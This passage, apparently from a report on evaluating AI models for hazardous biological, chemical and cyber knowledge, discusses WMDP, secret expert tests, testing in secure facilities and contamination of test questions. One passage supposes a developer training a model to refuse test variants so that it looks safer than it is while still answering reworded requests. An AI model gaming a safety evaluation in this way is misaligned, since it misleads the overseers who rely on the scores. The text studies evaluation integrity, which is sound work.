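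Anyone can run the test, compare models and criticise the questions. Another advantage, according to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), is that models rarely refuse harmless questions, so the score reflects a model's knowledge rather than its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The toolkit doesn't need a written answer, because it checks which of the four options the model gives the highest probability.

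The weaknesses are also easy to see, partly because the questions are public. *Deep Ignorance* removed every biology question that three other models could answer from the options alone. That cut the set from 1,273 questions to 868, so nearly a third of the original questions could be answered without being read. Strong models also get similar scores. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open models answered 78% to 86% of the biology questions and 65% to 77% of the chemistry questions correctly, and the best two were 0.1 percentage points apart on biology. The report uses the scores to show that its own model has no more knowledge than comparable open models. The test is good enough for that, but it doesn't show whether any of the four could help someone make a weapon.

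Developers also use WMDP to check whether they have removed hazardous knowledge from a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a lower score doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, and that answers to written questions may not predict how much a model would help in a real laboratory.

The Virology Capabilities Test gets closer to laboratory work. Experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and left out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used the 107 questions that don't need images. Experts had answered only 21.1% of those correctly, so a model can beat them and still get most wrong. The report describes the result as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. The report also uses a newer test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities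 Test, on pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons.

Evaluation questions become riskier to publish as they get closer to the real danger. Their owner can share them only with trusted testers, which also helps keep them out of training data. Outside researchers then have to trust that the questions are sound, and would have trouble finding a flaw like the one in WMDP's answer options.

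### Taking the model to the secret

A government can also leave its secrets where they are and bring the model to them. The NNSA did this with Claude 3 Sonnet, and intelligence agencies have since tested a much stronger model, Mythos, on real targets in a joint exercise with Anthropic. Finley (2026) reported on the exercise for the Associated Press in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. It was part of a programme for finding and fixing software flaws, but it also showed, more realistically than any synthetic test could, what the model could do to some of the most secure computers in the country.

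The public learned very little from it. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the tool had got into nearly all of the country's classified systems within hours, citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). An unnamed official told Finley that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Breaking into a system is much more serious than finding a weakness in it, and outsiders can't tell which happened.

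Secure testing may become more common. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that sets up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Developers can choose whether to take part.

The table compares the four approaches.

| Approach | What protects the secret | Realism | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts from cleared examples | Officials' review of the examples | Moderate; misses unexpected real conversations | The published scores, but not the prompts |
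| Public proxy questions | The questions leave the secret out | Low | Questions, answers and scores |
| Expert questions with limited access | Limits on content and on who sees them | Higher | Mostly the scores |
| Tests inside secure facilities | Secure buildings and cleared staff | Highest | Whatever officials choose to disclose |

### Synthetic variants in later training data

A set of test questions can lose its value even if no one publishes it. Suppose an evaluator has 300 secret questions and asks a language model to write ten variants of each, so that testers can use the variants while the originals stay secret. The variants go to several developers and contractors. Some end up in training data, perhaps because a contractor saved them in a shared folder or because the company that hosts the language model trains on its customers' prompts. A model trained on that data learns the answers,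 and its score on the original questions goes up.

If variants of 100 of the 300 questions leak in this way, a model that would have answered 40% of all the questions correctly might answer 90% of those 100 correctly. Its overall score would rise from 40% to 57%, although it knows no more about the rest of the subject. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists this kind of contamination among the reasons models can look more capable than they are.

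Contamination can also make a model look safer than it is. A developer might train a model to refuse variants of the dangerous requests in an evaluation. The model will then probably refuse the originals when tested, but it may still answer a request for the same information in a form the variants didn't cover.

Developers usually look for contamination by searching their training data for copies of the test. This misses variants, which share too little wording with the original questions. Similarly, a comparison of characters missed most of the alignment data that Barbero and colleagues extracted. A search by meaning would do better, but it requires the original questions, which the evaluator can't hand over. The evaluator would therefore have to run the search, and developers tend to guard their training data closely.

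Experiments on other kinds of text suggest the risk is real. Amin and colleagues could often tell which private texts a language model had rewritten, even when the model had been told not to copy sentences. In Mitchell and colleagues' audit, a model trained only on synthetic emails could complete some of the emails planted in the original data. Neither experiment used dangerous-capability tests, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Until someone measures it, the cautious course is to treat each variant as secret as the question it came from and to generate the variants on a machine the evaluator controls, although this removes much of the convenience of synthetic questions.

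### Checking a secret test from outside

Cryptography can solve part of the trust problem. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that a developer could use one to prove that a particular private model got the stated result on a particular evaluation, without disclosing the model's weights or training data. This would stop a developer from inventing a score or secretly testing a different model. It would not show that the questions were good, or that the model hadn't trained on variants of them.

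To show how good a public proxy test is, an agency with a secret test could run both on the same models and publish the scores. If the two tests ranked 20 models in nearly the same order, outsiders would have some reason to rely on the public one between secret tests, but not if the rankings differed. Publishing two scores per model would reveal very little about the secret questions, though the agency would still have to decide whether it was safe to reveal which models did best.
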